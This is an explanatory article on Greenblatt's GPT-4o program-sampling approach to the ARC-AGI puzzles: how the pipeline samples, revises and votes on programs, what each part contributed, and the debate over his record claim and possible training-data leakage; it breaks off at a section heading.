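# Program sampling with GPT-4o on ARC-AGI and the debate over what it showed

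## The puzzles and the claim that language models could not solve them

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI, is a set of coloured-grid puzzles that François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published in 2019 as a test of intelligence for both machines and people. Each puzzle shows a few examples of an unstated rule, which the solver has to work out and apply to a new grid. People on average solve well over half of the puzzles. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, did badly on them for years, and Chollet took this as evidence that they cannot handle anything really new to them.

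In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* ("SoTA" means "state of the art", the best result so far). He had GPT-4o, a commercial language model from OpenAI, write thousands of short programs for each puzzle, and he kept the programs that reproduced the worked examples. The method solved half of a sample of the harder puzzles. When testers asked GPT-4o for the answers directly, it solved 9%. The debate that followed was about what this gap shows about the model. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of the same collection, reports that newer reasoning models have come close to solving all of it.

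Chollet originally called the puzzles ARC. He and his collaborators added "AGI", for artificial general intelligence, to avoid confusion with other tests. They now call the 2019 puzzles ARC-AGI-1 to distinguish them from a harder successor they released in 2025 (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*).

### What a task looks like

Each puzzle, called a task, consists of demonstration pairs, each an input grid with its correct output grid, and one or more test inputs whose outputs the solver must produce. According to the official guide from ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the benchmark, a task has two to ten demonstration pairs, typically three, and one to three test inputs, typically one. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30. Each cell holds one of ten values, shown to people as colours and given to computers as digits. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence*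 (2019), which introduced the puzzles, gives the median grid size as nine cells high and ten wide.

The solver must choose the output's height and width and fill in every cell. If any cell is wrong, the task counts as failed.

In one of the example tasks in Chollet's paper, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. In a simplified version, the first demonstration input is a single row of six cells, with red in the first cell, blue in the fifth and black elsewhere. In the output, red is in the fourth cell and blue has not moved. From this pair alone, the rule could be "move red three cells to the right" or "put red in the fourth cell". The second pair rules out both guesses, because blue is in the second cell and red moves from the sixth to the third. The last pair is a column with red at the top and blue at the bottom, and in the output red is directly above blue, so the rule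 cannot be about left and right either. The test input is a six-by-six grid with blue in the top row of the third column and red in the fifth row of the same column. The correct answer is a grid of the same size with blue where it was, red just beneath it in the second row, and black everywhere else.

Real tasks are usually more complicated. Another of Chollet's examples requires extending a line, turning it at obstacles and reaching a goal by an efficient route. But he tried to limit every task to what he calls core knowledge, which consists of knowing that objects hold together and persist, knowing that some things act towards goals, and understanding small numbers and elementary geometry. Children have this knowledge by about the age of four. No task needs language or facts about the world.

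The restriction follows from his definition of intelligence, which he equates with the efficiency of acquiring skills, as opposed to the skills themselves. In schematic form, a task adds to a system's intelligence in proportion to

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience).

A system that becomes highly skilled after practising on millions of similar problems therefore scores low, because the measure divides by experience. This is why the tasks are meant to be new to both the system and its developers.

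Chollet advised anyone who wanted to solve the puzzles to treat them as program synthesis, the search for a program that reproduces given input-output examples. For the red-and-blue task, such a program would find the red object, find the blue one, and shift red until the two touch. His sketch of a solver starts from a domain-specific language (DSL), a small set of hand-written grid operations such as "find the objects" or "move until contact". A search combines these operations into candidate programs, keeps those that turn every demonstration input into its output, ranks them by some criterion such as simplicity, and runs the best three on the test input. Fitting the demonstrations is not enough, because a program that merely stored the three outputs in the example above would fit them all but have no output for the test grid.

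### The four sets

ARC Prize divides the tasks into four sets.

| Set | Tasks | Access | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 400 | Public, with answers | Easier tasks for learning the format and developing a system |
| Public evaluation set | 400 | Public, with answers | Harder tasks on which developers can test their own systems |
| Semi-private evaluation set | 100 | Unpublished, but exposed to the companies whose models ARC Prize tests | Checking systems that run on commercial models over the internet |
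| Private evaluation set | 100 | Hidden | Scoring the offline prize competition |

The 2019 paper described a single private set of 200 tasks, and the semi-private set dates from mid-2024. Greenblatt worked with the public evaluation set, which his post calls the "public test set". ARC Prize meant the three evaluation sets to be equally hard, but they differed in difficulty.

The number of guesses allowed per test input has also changed, from three in Chollet's paper to two under the current rules. The paper allowed three to account for ambiguous tasks and mistakes in filling in the grid, and the only feedback was whether a guess was right or wrong. Greenblatt's 50% score is based on three guesses.

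### How people score

In June 2024, the commonly cited human score on ARC-AGI was 85%. Chollet gave this figure for average people and thought that any smart person should get 90 to 95%. The 85% seems to come from an experiment in which participants got 83.8% right on 40 tasks. LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) point out in *H-ARC* that all 40 came from the easier training set, so the figure was not directly comparable to a machine's score on the public evaluation set, which contains different puzzles.

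LeGris and colleagues recruited 1,729 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and assigned most of them five random tasks from one of the two public sets. Around ten people tried each evaluation task, with three attempts each. The average success rate was 76.2% on the training set and 64.2% on the public evaluation set, where it fell to 60.2% counting only two attempts and 47.8% counting only one. On the evaluation tasks, 242 of 946 participants gave up early, so the researchers also computed bounds. The evaluation average would be 55.9% if the dropouts had failed every task they skipped and 68.9% if they had solved them all.

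In the same data, 98.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one person, but a typical online worker, paid a flat ten dollars with a possible one-dollar bonus, failed about a third of the harder ones. LeGris and colleagues warn that the average depends on things like pay and recruitment and is not a fixed measure of human ability. Before these figures were available, Greenblatt guessed that typical workers would score about 70% on the public evaluation set, which was not far off.

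Much less is known about human performance on the hidden sets. Chollet and colleagues report that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks and together solved every one. This shows that the tasks are fair, but it is not evidence of how well the average person would do. For the semi-private set, ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* says only in general terms that people can solve all the tasks.

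### Chollet's claim

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Training sets its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. Given a prompt, the model generates a continuation, called a completion. Generation involves chance, so the same prompt can yield many different completions, each called a sample. A model can also adapt to examples in its prompt without changing its weights. For example, given a few English words with their translations into an invented language, it may translate the next one correctly. Researchers call this in-context learning, though Chollet doubted that it involves much learning.

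On 11 June 2024, Chollet explained his view in a long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. He described a language model as a large "interpolative memory" that training fills with small solution programs. Given a familiar kind of problem, he said, the model retrieves a suitable program and applies it, which he was willing to call reasoning in one sense. He thought models could barely do a harder kind of reasoning, which is building a new program on the spot from pieces of old ones when nothing in memory fits. His example was the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. He said models could handle shifts of three or five, because those are common on the internet, but would fail with nine, although the procedure is the same.

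Chollet argued from the puzzles by ruling out other explanations for the models' failures. Models cannot be failing for lack of knowledge, since even a child knows enough to solve the puzzles. Nor can the tasks be too complex, since each can be solved by a short Python program. Patel suggested that the format might be to blame, because the model receives strings of digits where a person sees a picture, and people would struggle with the digits too. Chollet replied that the grids are small and easy to write out as a sequence. He added that models with extra training on some of the tasks do well on slight variations of them, so they can evidently read a grid and represent a solution. He concluded that the only remaining difference is that each task is unfamiliar, which makes the puzzles hard to solve by memorisation, and that models fail them because they depend on memory.

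This argument works by eliminating other explanations for low scores, and there is reason to think it considered too few. Greenblatt found that GPT-4o often misreported which colours were where, could not extract cell colours from images of grids larger than 12 by 12, and constantly made small coding mistakes such as off-by-one errors. Chollet's point about extra training partly answers this, because it suggests that models can learn to read the digits, but it does not show that a model without such training reads them reliably. A low score may therefore reflect trouble with reading the grids and keeping track of details, as well as a weakness in reasoning.

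Chollet's claim was about language models as most people use them, with fixed weights, taking a prompt and returning an answer. He did not rule out good results from systems that contained a language model. One entrant, Jack Cole, had already reached about 35% with a small model, and Chollet praised the work. But Cole had trained the model on millions of artificial puzzles and then trained it further on each test task as it came up, and Chollet said that without this last step the score would drop to 1 or 2%. He expected the eventual solution to combine learned models with program search. He also granted that language models generalise to some degree, and that people rely on memory much of the time.

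The models of the day did badly under direct prompting, the simplest form of the test, in which the tester asks the model for the output grid with a plain prompt and uses no program search or tuning. ARC Prize tested several models this way, "with minimal prompt engineering". GPT-4o solved 9% of the public evaluation set and 5% of the semi-private set, and Google's Gemini 1.5 solved 8% and 4.5%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 21% and 14%, which was still poor but more than twice GPT-4o's scores.

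### How Greenblatt came to try

The interview also launched ARC Prize, a competition that Chollet had set up with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier. The prize pool was a little over a million dollars, with $500,000 for the first team to reach 85% on the private set. Entries had to run without internet access, on one modest graphics chip, within about twelve hours. These rules excluded GPT-4o and every other model available only over the internet. Patel regretted this, because he and Chollet had been arguing about the abilities of those models. He wondered how much effort anyone had put into building a scaffold (also called a harness) for them, meaning the prompts, code and selection rules around a model, and whether the capability might be "latent" in a model like Claude. Such work is usually called elicitation, which means bringing out the best performance that a given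 model can produce on a task. The term somewhat implies that the model already has the ability, and Chollet would not have accepted that.

Greenblatt had started his attempt a few days before the interview. Patel had discussed the puzzles with Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood Research, and Shlegeris told Greenblatt that he could surely beat the existing record with language models. During the recording, Patel told his guests that Greenblatt and Shlegeris had got 25% on the public tasks with Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, partly by having it write Python code. Chollet did not object to the code. He said that cheating would be guessing what the test contains and training a model on millions of puzzles like it. The version that Greenblatt published on 17 June used GPT-4o and had taken him about six days.

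Greenblatt defended the capability reading, which is that the score revealed an ability that direct prompting had missed. On this reading, a few thousand programs are far too few to include the right one unless GPT-4o already works out something of each new rule from the examples in its prompt. The search reading is that the score came mainly from search and from the person who designed it, and so is weak evidence about GPT-4o. This reading is based on the point, which ARC Prize later illustrated with Greenblatt's method, that accuracy keeps rising with computing power wherever an outside check can recognise a right answer.

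## How GPT-4o's programs were written, revised and chosen

Greenblatt compared his method to AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests. A contest problem consists of a description in English and a few example tests, which are inputs with their correct outputs. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) had language models write up to a million programs for each problem and ran them all on the example tests. About 99% failed, but thousands could still be left, and the contest format allowed only ten submissions. The researchers therefore grouped the remaining programs by their outputs on further inputs and submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group. With a million samples per problem, the system solved 34.2% of the problems in their validation set, none of which were in the training data.

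The scheme carries over to ARC-AGI because the demonstration pairs can serve as example tests. But an ARC-AGI task has no description in English, so the model has to work out the rule from the pairs before it can write a useful program. GPT-4o also had no special preparation, whereas Li and colleagues had trained their models on contest solutions. Greenblatt drew far fewer samples, 8,160 per task. He used 3,040 of them to ask for corrections to programs that almost worked, a step that AlphaCode lacks.

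### The prompt

An invented task, much easier than the real ones, can illustrate each stage. Each grid is a row of six cells, where 0 is black, 2 is red, 3 is green and 5 is grey.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 0 2 0 0 5 0 | 0 2 3 3 5 0 |
| Second demonstration | 2 0 0 0 0 5 | 2 3 3 3 3 5 |
| Test | 0 5 0 0 2 0 | to be found |

The rule is to paint everything between the red cell and the grey cell green. The red cell is to the left of the grey one in both demonstrations but to its right in the test.

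Greenblatt's code first checks whether any demonstration's output differs in size from its input. He wrote one prompt for tasks where the size changes and another for tasks, like this one, where it does not. Both prompts include worked examples for the model to imitate (known as few-shot prompting), which he wrote by hand with meticulous step-by-step reasoning. Including images, a prompt was about 30,000 tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads text).

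GPT-4o is instructed to reason about the rule, then about how to express it in code, before writing the Python program. Each sample therefore contains reasoning as well as a program, but the later stages use only the program.

Greenblatt tested prompt changes on training tasks and on 100 tasks from the public evaluation set, separate from the 100 on which he reported his score. He mostly chose which worked examples to include and which to put at the beginning or end, where he thought the model would probably attend more to them. He also considered sorting the tasks into many more categories, each with its own prompt and tools. He wrote that this would probably have helped but would also have partly defeated the purpose of the benchmark.

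GPT-4o receives every grid both as an image and as text. Each cell in the images is 40 pixels wide. Greenblatt chose this size after several tests, though he wrote on Redwood Research's blog that the exact size made little difference. He put more work into the text. When the input and output grids are the same size, the fullest version of the prompt describes a grid in several ways, shown here in simplified form for the first demonstration.

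| Text form | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Every cell with its position | 0 at A1, 2 at B1, 0 at C1, 0 at D1, 5 at E1, 0 at F1 |
| The cells of each colour, grouped into connected shapes | 0: (A1), (C1, D1), (F1); 2: (B1); 5: (E1) |
| The same shapes, moved to the top left corner | (C1, D1) becomes (A1, B1) |
| Differences between input and output | 0 becomes 3 at C1 and D1 |

The positions follow spreadsheet notation, so GPT-4o does not have to count cells to know where one is. Moving shapes to the corner makes two copies of a shape look identical in the text wherever they are in the grid. The list of differences gives GPT-4o the most help of the four. In the invented task, it shows that two black cells turned green, so GPT-4o only has to work out why those two changed. Greenblatt's code therefore does some of the visual analysis before GPT-4o starts, which became one of the points in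 the argument over credit.

### The first attempts

Greenblatt collected 5,120 first attempts per task from four versions of the prompt, called V0, V1, V1.1 and V2. He took 1,024 from each of the first three and 2,048 from V2, the best. The same prompt yields thousands of different programs, some based on different ideas about the rule and others differing only in how they implement the same idea.

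A typical first attempt at the invented task might look like this:

```python
def transform(grid):
    out = [row[:] for row in grid]
    for row in out:
        if 2 in row and 5 in row:
            red, grey = row.index(2), row.index(5)
            for c in range(red + 1, grey - 1):
                row[c] = 3
    return out
```

The program copies the grid, finds the red and grey cells in each row, and paints the cells between them green. The idea is right, but the code has an off-by-one error. Python's `range` already stops before its second number, so subtracting one from `grey` makes the painting stop one cell too early. On the first demonstration the program returns 0 2 3 0 5 0, with D1 still black.

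The pipeline checks each program by running it on the demonstration inputs, and a program fails if even one output cell is wrong. This program gets one cell wrong in each of the two demonstrations.

*HYSYNTH* (2024), which used language models to guide a conventional program search, provides a real example of such a near miss. The researchers sampled ten programs from GPT-4o for an ARC task in which every grey object must take the colour of its single-cell neighbour. The programs were in a DSL, whereas Greenblatt used Python. Six of the ten were the same, almost correct program. It recoloured each grey object to match a neighbour but didn't specify that the neighbour must be a single cell, which made the instruction ambiguous because every grey object had several neighbours. An exact check would have counted all six as failures.

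### Ranking and revising the near misses

If at least 32 of the first attempts reproduce all the demonstrations, the pipeline skips revision, on the assumption that the right answer is probably already among them. Most tasks fell short of that number, and for these the pipeline picks the 12 most promising failures to revise.

It measures how wrong a program is by Hamming distance, the number of cells in which its output differs from the correct one. The faulty program above has a distance of 1 on each demonstration. A program that returns its input unchanged has distances of 2 and 4. For each demonstration, the pipeline ranks all the candidates by distance, and then it combines a program's ranks r₁ to rₙ over the n demonstrations into their geometric mean:

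(r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

The program with the lowest geometric mean of its ranks is chosen. Compared with an ordinary average, this favours programs that come very close on at least one demonstration. With two demonstrations, a program ranked 1st on one and 100th on the other gets √(1 × 100) = 10, while a program ranked 50th on both gets 50, although their ordinary averages are 50.5 and 50.

The pipeline also skips programs that do not produce a valid grid or that change the grid's size when it should stay the same. It slightly penalizes programs that are too similar to ones already picked, so that the 12 chosen programs do not all share the same mistake. Programs from V2 get a small advantage. Greenblatt guessed at some of these settings and reported that the details of the ranking did not seem to matter much.

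The 3,040 revisions are spread unevenly over the 12 programs. The best-ranked program gets the most, and each of the others about a quarter fewer than the one before. (Greenblatt lists 384 for the first, 288 for the second and 224 for the third, but a series like that adds up to only about 1,500 over 12 programs, half of the total he gives.)

For each revision, GPT-4o receives the task, the faulty program, the program's output on the demonstrations, and a text list of the cells where that output is wrong. Here the list would show D1 black instead of green in the first demonstration and E1 black instead of green in the second. Both cells come just before the grey one, a fairly direct clue that the error is in where the loop ends. The revision prompt has its own handwritten examples of step-by-step correction, some taken from cases that GPT-4o had failed to fix with an earlier prompt.

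One natural correction changes the second number in the loop:

```python
for c in range(red + 1, grey):
```

Another also allows for the two cells being the other way round:

```python
for c in range(min(red, grey) + 1, max(red, grey)):
```

Both corrected programs reproduce both demonstrations.

Greenblatt's published method has only one round of revision. An earlier version had several, and he thought that adding them back might help substantially. He left them out partly because of cost. OpenAI's service could draw many completions from one prompt cheaply, but it had no flexible way to reuse the long part that different prompts shared. This made it much cheaper to ask for hundreds of corrections to one program than to take hundreds of programs through several corrections each. Berman later used several rounds with an Anthropic model, as he describes in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub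 using Sonnet 3.5*. In his third generation, the model writes ten revisions of each of the three best programs so far, and in the fourth it writes three revisions of each of the best five.

### Choosing three answers

The pipeline now takes every program that reproduced the demonstrations, runs it on the test input, and counts how many programs produce each output grid. The three most common grids become the three guesses.

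In the invented task, suppose that 70 revised programs reproduce both demonstrations and that none of the first attempts did. Forty of them contain the simpler correction. Since red is to the right of grey in the test grid, their loop covers no cells and they return the grid unchanged. Another 22 handle both orders and return the correct answer, 0 5 3 3 2 0. The remaining eight start at the red cell and paint to the right until something blocks them, so here they paint the last cell of the row and return 0 5 0 0 2 3.

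The pipeline discards any output identical to the test input, because no ARC-AGI task has such an answer. The correct grid therefore leads with 22 votes, whereas a plain count would put the unchanged grid first. Greenblatt says this rule was more important than one might expect, mainly because programs that change nothing can do well on Hamming distance. They can do so because most cells stay the same in many tasks.

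If fewer than three different grids remain, as in this case, a second vote chooses the rest. It includes programs that failed at least one demonstration and gives more weight to those that came closer. Greenblatt did not think this mattered much either. The third guess also added little, since the score would have been 48% instead of 50% with two guesses per test input.

The vote is needed because a program that reproduces all the demonstrations can still be wrong on the test input, as *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) points out. Voting helps if correct programs agree with one another and wrong ones fail in different ways. Li and colleagues suggest that this is also why starting with the largest groups helped. This pattern does not always hold, as the 40 programs above show.

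*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) gives some idea of how often voting fails. Its system, SOAR, also samples and revises Python programs for ARC-AGI, but it trains the model on the results as well. SOAR chooses its answers by a vote, weighting each program by how many demonstrations it gets right. At its best it solved 52% of the public evaluation set. It would have scored 57.25% if a task counted as solved whenever any program produced the correct grid, so the vote missed a correct grid on about one task in twenty.

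### What each part added

Greenblatt reported scores for several partial versions of the method on the same 100 tasks from the public evaluation set, so one percentage point is one task.

| Prompt | What changed | First attempts | Revisions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | One prompt for all tasks, with grids as plain rows of digits | 1,024 | 0 | 25% |
| V1 | Separate prompts by grid size; spreadsheet-style text forms; partly different examples | 1,024 | 0 | 27% |
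| V1.1 | Different examples | 1,024 | 0 | 28% |
| V2 | List of input-output differences; different examples | 1,024 | 0 | 30% |
| V2 | More samples | 2,048 | 0 | 34% |
| All four | Samples combined | 5,120 | 0 | 37% |
| All four | Revision added | 5,120 | 3,040 | 50% |

With 100 tasks, the standard error of a score is about five points. The differences from one prompt to the next are only a task or two and could easily be luck. Rerunning the method also changes the result a little. An earlier version scored 51%, and after Greenblatt fixed a bug and ran it again, the score was 50%. One of the three example tasks in his post was solved in the earlier run but not in the later one. The gain from revision, 13 tasks, is too large to attribute to luck.

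Combining the four prompts did not help much. Greenblatt would have expected the same 37% from 4,096 samples from V2 alone, and he used the older prompts largely because he already had samples from them.

The improvements look bigger when measured in samples. Greenblatt estimated that V0 alone would need about 43,000 samples per task to reach 37%, and that reaching 50% without revision would take about 100,000 with V2 and about 1.5 million with V0. In *State of the art*, a set of notes on earlier work, the ARC Prize competitor ironbar accordingly credits better grid representations and revision with each reducing the number of samples needed roughly tenfold.

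These multiples call for caution because the score rises by only about three points for each doubling of V2's samples, so even a modest improvement in score is equivalent to a very large number of extra samples. The estimates also go far beyond what Greenblatt ran. Getting from 1,024 samples to 1.5 million takes more than ten doublings, and he expected the fitted curve to fail in fewer than ten. A more reliable comparison is that, at 1,024 samples, the best prompt solved five more tasks than the first.

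The table also lacks a useful comparison with GPT-4o writing code directly, without reasoning first, using the same number of samples. Greenblatt had no figures for this. V0 was already a careful prompt, so comparing it with V2 doesn't show how much careful prompting helped overall. It is therefore unclear how much the handwritten reasoning, which took him a good deal of time, contributed. He suspected that some of his meticulousness was wasted, since GPT-4o did not follow the examples closely.

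Greenblatt told the blog's readers that a later version of the method scored 36% with about 256 samples per task and only two guesses. That is nearly as high as the published version scored with 5,120 first attempts.

He also ran the published method, with the same settings, on 100 training tasks he had kept out of his tuning. It scored 72%, not far below the 76.2% that LeGris and colleagues later measured for online workers on the training set. Without revision it would have scored 66%.

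### Why revision made such a difference

Greenblatt was surprised by how much revision helped. On both the evaluation and training sets, it solved about a fifth of the tasks that the first attempts had left unsolved. This raised the share of tasks solved by about 13 percentage points on the evaluation set, where 63% had been unsolved, and by about six points on the easier training set, where 34% had been unsolved.

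Drawing 3,040 more samples would explain roughly two points of the gain. Greenblatt's fitted curve rises three points per doubling, and going from 5,120 samples to 8,160 is about two thirds of a doubling. The same number of fresh attempts would therefore have brought the score to about 39%, and the other 11 points come from using the samples for revision.

Pourcel and colleagues made this comparison with equal numbers of samples. They gave five openly available models 6,000 samples per task on the full public evaluation set, either all as fresh attempts or as 3,000 fresh attempts followed by 3,000 revisions. Every model scored higher with revision, by between 6.5 and 12.4 points. The largest gain was for a model of the Qwen family, which rose from 12.88% with fresh attempts alone to 25.25% with revision. Their procedure was more flexible than Greenblatt's, because a revised program could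 be revised again and the system kept shifting its effort towards the most promising candidates. Even so, results from five models on 400 tasks are much better evidence than results from one model on 100, and for all five, revision was a better use of the later samples.

Outside ARC-AGI, the benefit of having a model correct its programs is less clear. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, tested GPT-4 and two weaker models on ordinary programming problems, again counting each correction as a sample. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs and corrected each once, its pass rate was 5% higher than with the same number of fresh programs. When it wrote two programs and tried ten corrections of each, the rate was 3% lower. They found that having many different first attempts mattered most, because one of them was then more likely to be close to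 correct and repairable.

This explains much of Greenblatt's result. Olausson and colleagues used at most 50 samples per problem, while Greenblatt's pipeline could pick the 12 best out of 5,120. It could also pick them well, because a grid with one wrong cell is visibly better than a grid with forty. A simple pass or fail test would not show which programs were nearly right.

The feedback is also unusually specific. In the study of ordinary programming, the main obstacle was finding out what was wrong with the code. The share of GPT-4's repaired programs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6% when human programmers, rather than GPT-4 itself, explained the faults. A list of wrong cells is less helpful than a human explanation, but it locates the fault. It also comes from running the program, so it is correct even when GPT-4o has misread the grid.

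*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) proposes an explanation for why language models can use such feedback. Code on the internet often comes with a history of failed attempts followed by a working version. A model trained to continue such histories should, when given a failed attempt and its result, tend to write the kind of program that would come next. The paper compares this to Thompson sampling, a strategy that picks each option with the probability that it is the best, given current beliefs, and updates those beliefs after every result. The experimental evidence is indirect: as feedback accumulates, the programs become more stable but remain varied. If the explanation is right, revision changes the distribution that programs are drawn from, whereas fresh samples come from the original distribution.

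### GPT-4o's weaknesses

Greenblatt thought that several weaknesses other than poor reasoning held GPT-4o back, especially its poor vision. Besides getting colours wrong, GPT-4o often named shapes that were not there, and it was already quite bad at reading images of 8 by 8 cells, well below 12 by 12. To see what this is like, he suggested trying to solve the puzzles from the text alone, without drawing the grids, or blindfolded, dictating Python to a friend. The text forms were meant to make up for the poor vision, but they may not have been the best possible. For example, he wrote the colours as digits and later thought that names might work better.

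GPT-4o was weakest at writing programs that had to manipulate shapes. Revision is well suited to slips such as off-by-one errors, because the program usually contains the right idea and the fault shows up in the output.

GPT-4o seemed to Greenblatt to become noticeably worse once a prompt exceeded 32,000 to 40,000 tokens. His prompts were already about 30,000 tokens long, so he had little room for more examples or fuller descriptions. GPT-4o also did not make full use of the examples it had. It consistently wrote shorter answers than they called for, even when the instructions about length were very specific.

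He expected a model without these weaknesses to do significantly better with the same method. This is plausible, but it rests on his experience with GPT-4o rather than a count of how many tasks failed because of vision and how many because GPT-4o never found the rule. He also attributed some of the failures to GPT-4o being "very dumb", and thought that a smart person with only the text and plenty of time would do far better.

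An earlier experiment with GPT-4, the previous model, tested finding the rule and writing the code separately. In *Hypothesis Search* (2023), GPT-4 wrote 64 possible rules in words for each of 100 randomly selected ARC tasks, and a person found a correct one for 49 tasks. GPT-4 then tried to turn each of these into a program, with eight attempts and up to three rounds of correction, and succeeded for 33. It failed to write a working program for a third of the tasks where it had the right rule, which fits Greenblatt's complaint about coding. But more tasks failed because GPT-4 never stated a correct rule, and better coding alone would not have solved those 51.

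## Whether the score was a record and whether the answers had leaked

Greenblatt called 50% a state-of-the-art result in the post's title and compared it with an earlier best of 34% in the text. A fair comparison requires the same tasks (or tasks picked in the same way from one pool), the same number of guesses, and about the same prior exposure to the answers. Greenblatt's comparison did not meet the task requirement. The difference in guesses turned out to be minor, and exposure to the answers became a separate dispute.

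### Scores from two different sets

Jack Cole's team, MindsAI, had scored the 34% in 2023 on the private evaluation set, whereas Greenblatt had used the public one. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell writes in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024) that Buck Shlegeris announced the result on X, using the 51% from the earlier run, and that it shocked many people who worked on the puzzles. In her account, he and Greenblatt had confused the two sets. A footnote in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* suggests that they instead underestimated the difference between them. It acknowledges that the earlier scores came from the private set but adds that this "shouldn't matter much", because the two sets were supposed to be statistically alike.

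MindsAI's own scores show that they were not. Commenters under the post collected these figures:

| System | Guesses | Public evaluation set | Private evaluation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindsAI | 2 | 52% | 34% |
| MindsAI | 3 | 54% | 37% |
| Greenblatt | 2 | 48% | not run |
| Greenblatt | 3 | 50% | not run |

MindsAI's system scored 17 or 18 points lower on the private tasks than on the public ones, a bigger gap than the 16-point improvement Greenblatt had reported. On the public tasks, the only ones on which both systems had been tested, MindsAI's scored four points higher than Greenblatt's. One commenter knew of another public score of at least 60%.

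Chollet, whom the commenters quoted, gave several reasons for the gap. He had written the private tasks last, and they were more varied. The public set contained more easy tasks. Nobody had calibrated the two sets to be equally difficult, and with only 100 private tasks, some of the gap could be chance. He also thought MindsAI had accidentally overfitted to the public set, adjusting its system until it did better on those tasks than on new ones.

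If the private tasks were simply harder, Greenblatt's score should fall on them too. One commenter expected this and predicted a private score well below 50%. If MindsAI had instead overfitted, its drop is weak evidence about how Greenblatt's method would do, since he had developed it in six days and tested it on tasks he had kept out of his tuning. Greenblatt thought it reasonably likely, though unclear, that MindsAI had overfitted.

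He nevertheless endorsed the correction. He wrote that he would not have claimed a record had he known that the earlier system did about as well as his on the public set. He added links to the corrections near the top of the post, though the title still includes "SoTA". He also changed the description of the 34% from a score on "this dataset" to one on "a similarly difficult dataset", which was still generous given the gap in MindsAI's scores. He promised to retract the claim if a test on hidden tasks went badly.

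### One hundred tasks and three guesses

Greenblatt ran his method on 100 of the 400 public tasks to save money. If a method solves a share *p* of a large pool of tasks, its score on a random sample of *n* has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05,

or five percentage points. A 95% range is about twice that on either side, so the sample is compatible with anything from 40% to 60%. (The error is slightly smaller, about 4.3 points, if the aim is only to estimate the score on these 400 tasks, because the sample already includes a quarter of them.) The four points between Greenblatt and MindsAI on the public set are well within this range, so the figures do not establish which system was better there. The 16 points between 50% and 34% would have been hard to put down to chance, but the difference between the sets was enough to account for them.

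The number of guesses mattered less. Greenblatt had assumed that the earlier results were also based on three guesses. Without the third guess, his score falls by two points, and MindsAI's falls by two points on the public set and three on the private one.

### The leak objection

The public tasks and their answers are on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. AI companies train language models on material from GitHub, so GPT-4o had probably been trained on the tasks Greenblatt used to test it. One commenter objected that the model had trained on the very benchmark it was said to beat. This objection did not apply to MindsAI's private score.

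ARC Prize had the same worry about all public scores, and pointed out that GitHub also holds example programs from past contests and research. These programs could matter more than the answers for Greenblatt's method, because the system has to write a program that reproduces every demonstration and then gives the correct output for the test input. A memorised solution program would do both, while a memorised output grid would be of limited use.

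Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that leaked data explained much of his score, and GPT-4o's result under direct prompting offers some support for this. When asked for the output grids, which are in the public files, GPT-4o produced the right one for only 9% of the tasks, so it evidently could not recite most of the answers on request. But a model might still reproduce a memorized solution once in a thousand attempts, and Greenblatt drew thousands and kept the ones that worked. Ruling this out required running the method on tasks that GPT-4o could not have seen.

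### The rerun on unseen tasks

Within weeks, ARC Prize opened a second leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub, for systems that needed internet access, and ranked them by their scores on the public set. It checked high scores against the semi-private set to catch systems with solutions hard-coded for the public tasks (ARC Prize, *Community Newsletter 2*, 2024).

| System | Public evaluation set | Semi-private evaluation set | Change |
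|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's method | 42% | 43% | +1 |
| icecuber | 39% | 17% | −22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct prompting | 21% | 14% | −7 |
| GPT-4o, direct prompting | 9% | 5% | −4 |

Icecuber is the program that won the 2020 competition, named after the online handle of its author, Johan Sokrates Wind. It searches by brute force through combinations of operations from a DSL. It contains no language model, so nothing can have leaked into it from GitHub, and yet it lost more than half its score. Chance cannot explain a drop of that size, since the standard error of the difference is between four and five points. Either the semi-private tasks are harder, or the program's operations happen to suit the public ones. (That a blind search solves 39% of the public set also matters for the argument over brute force.)

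If GPT-4o had been using leaked solutions, Greenblatt's method should have scored lower on tasks whose solutions nobody had published. Its score rose by a point on those tasks, while the other systems in the table did worse. Greenblatt concluded on Redwood Research's blog that there did not appear to be a serious leak.

The numbers give him limited support. The standard error is about five points for the 100 semi-private tasks and 2.5 for the 400 public ones, so the standard error of the difference is about 5.5 points. The result is therefore compatible with a true drop of up to ten points from the public to the semi-private tasks. Leaked answers could have undetectably added a few points to the public score, but they could hardly account for most of it.

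It is unclear why the method did not score lower on a set that seems harder. It may have done well on those 100 tasks by chance, or the set may be harder mainly for systems fitted to the public tasks, as Chollet suspected MindsAI's was. GPT-4o's four-point drop under direct prompting does not help decide between these explanations, because with scores this low it could easily be chance.

### A smaller version of the method

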